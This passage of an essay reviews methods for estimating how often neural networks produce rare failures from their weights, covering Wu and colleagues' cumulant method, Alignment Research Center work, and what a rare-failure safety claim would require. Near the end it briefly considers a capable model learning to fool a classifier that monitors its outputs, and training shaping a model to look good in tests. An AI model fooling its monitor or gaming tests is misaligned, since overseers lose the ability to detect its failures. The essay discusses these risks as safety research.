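2. Use the weights to calculate the means and covariances of the next layer's totals, along with higher-order statistics, called cumulants, that measure departures from a Gaussian.
3. Approximate the effect of the nonlinear function on these statistics.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and report the mean.

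A random network has too many high-order statistics to track, so the method ignores those above some order $K$. This works because each total sums many weakly dependent responses, so it is close to Gaussian over random inputs. The covariance of two different units is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, so its higher powers are negligible. A unit's covariance with itself doesn't shrink with width, so the method has to treat such terms separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate treatment, the error stopped falling as the networks widened.

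With the special treatment, the mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their fastest version needs about $1/n$ as much computation as sampling. The proof covers polynomial response functions, but the experiments used rectified linear units.

At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order statistics. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and in running time the current code is often slower than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. Depth divided by width thus limits this method, as it limits the expansion in $1/n$.

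The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinear function with a threshold that a unit's total rarely exceeded, then estimated how often it did. With the same amount of computation, sampling could test only 5,695 inputs, which probably wouldn't include a single event with a probability of one in 570,000. At about that probability, the method's relative error was below 30%. It continued to beat the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly one in 50 million.

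This result weakens the case for premise 4 more than a correct loss forecast does, because it concerns rare behavior in one particular network. It also shows that a calculation can rely on large width without treating the units as interchangeable, since the method uses every unit's own weights and averages over inputs. But the method succeeded on random networks, whose units have no learned roles.

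### Why trained networks are harder

Training can make a few high-order statistics important. Suppose each of 21 units is on for half of all inputs. The number of units that are on is always odd in network C and always even in network D. Within each network, all allowed combinations are equally likely. Any 20 of the units behave like independent coin tosses in both networks, but all 21 are on together for about one input in a million in C and never in D.

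If a dangerous output requires all 21 units, we can't tell C from D with any statistic of 20 units or fewer. A layer of 256 units contains about $3\times10^{30}$ groups of 21, which is too many to check, so we need some indication of which group matters.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives essentially this reason why the method needs changes before it can handle trained networks. The center's researchers hope to give the estimator "advice" about which high-order statistics to track, and to update it at every training step. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the weights into a structured part selected by training and a random part. Theories of protein folding similarly separate the native state from the misfolded shapes.

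This is still a research plan. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on a network with a very wide random hidden layer and a trained output layer. The researchers don't expect the original method to work even for this network, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones.

Very small trained networks show how far there is to go. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The researchers tried to calculate each network's accuracy from its weights:

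| Number of weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Calculation compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Error of about 1 in 13,000 | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive calculation yet |

The possible inputs to the smallest network can be divided into six regions, in each of which the network's decision follows a simple linear rule. In two of these regions, the rule weights the two inputs almost equally. The small difference between the weights, about 1 part in 2,048, accounts for nearly all the network's errors.

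In the largest network, they found clear roles for 5 of the 16 hidden units. One unit, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. This let them build a network by hand that had 22 hidden units and was 99% accurate. They still couldn't calculate the trained network's accuracy, because most of the other 11 units had denser connections and the small errors in their description added up. Finding interpretable mechanisms is therefore not enough to predict how often a network fails, even when it has only 432 weights.

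### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues propose dividing the study of deep learning into three fields, analogous to physics, biology and psychology. The physics would be a "learning mechanics" that predicts coarse statistics of training. The biology would be mechanistic interpretability, which looks for features and circuits. The psychology would be the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals. They expect all three to be necessary and place interpretability between the other two.

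They give the same answer to critics who think a theory of weights is too fine-grained to explain behavior. Their reply to those who consider language models too complicated for theory is that theories of small parts are already useful, for instance in choosing learning rates or tracing a model's output to its training data. They add that physics could help biology by establishing when its assumptions hold, such as that features are directions in activation space.

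*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response, accepts that some such theory will exist but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm in a particular network, let alone a rigorous tool for auditing one. The reviewer also considers the theory's practical record weak. The main exception is learning-rate transfer, which the reviewer thinks one could have found by experiment or from a toy model.

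The first objection is correct but hardly a refutation, since Simon and colleagues assign that job to interpretability. The second is harder to settle. According to the announcement of Simon and colleagues' paper, developers now use µP to train production-scale language models. The reviewer reports hearing from engineers that such academic theories have not helped with these models. The announcement comes from Simon's employer and the reviewer's report relies on private conversation, so neither is strong evidence.

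A commenter on the review notes that almost any dilute collection of molecules behaves like a gas, but the strength at which a piece of metal fractures can depend on the details of that piece. An engineer therefore has to inspect a particular beam to know whether it will crack. The average loss of a network is more like gas pressure, and a rare dangerous output is more like a fracture.

Many interpretability researchers would draw the same conclusion about networks. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay in favor of the physics approach, argues that if a one-sentence rhyme can defeat a model's safeguards, a theory that averages millions of parameters into one variable will miss the event that matters most. This is a good objection to relying on a single summary variable, but not to every use of averages, since Wu and colleagues' method estimates rare events by averaging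 over inputs. That method in its current form is still open to the objection if training has created a structure like network C's.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center take a third position. They agree that an estimate must account for learned structure, but they don't expect people to be able to read the explanation. It could be as large as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it.

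### What a safety claim would need

Suppose a developer claims that a model will fail on fewer than one request in a billion. If the model handles $N$ independent test requests without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/N$. Supporting the claim at that confidence level therefore requires about three billion requests without a failure, and the result applies only to requests like the ones tested.

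Knowing a model's structure could greatly reduce the number of inputs needed to detect a rare failure. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is $10^{-18}$. Detecting the catastrophe by direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$ inputs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

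The lower estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If one hidden trigger causes all three, the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher. Anyone who makes the lower estimate must therefore show that the network contains no such trigger. Premise 4 is true of rare behavior in trained networks in the sense that two networks can agree on every low-order average and still differ in the connections that determine whether a catastrophe can happen.

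An estimate also needs a realistic distribution of inputs. Hayek's original problem applies here, because the weights don't contain users' future requests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that developers must measure how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. The essay considers this safer than sampling the model's own behavior, because training may have shaped the model, but not the world, to look good in tests.

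But some users will search for inputs that cause failures. A failure rate of one in a billion offers little protection against someone who can find a bad input and send it repeatedly. A claim that accounts for such users must hold for every input they could find, which is closer to the worst-case guarantee that scale-aware interpretability aims for.

Developers would also need a reliable definition of failure. *Competing with sampling* considers a second AI system that classifies outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and warns that a more capable model might learn to fool it. If it did, an accurate estimate of how often the classifier labels outputs catastrophic would underestimate the danger.

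If all these problems were solved, developers could train a model to reduce its estimated failure rate, even for failures no one had observed. Wu and colleagues tried a small version of this by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. For networks with learned structure, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* admits that the group doesn't yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and says that continued failure on toy examples would be a serious warning about the whole approach.
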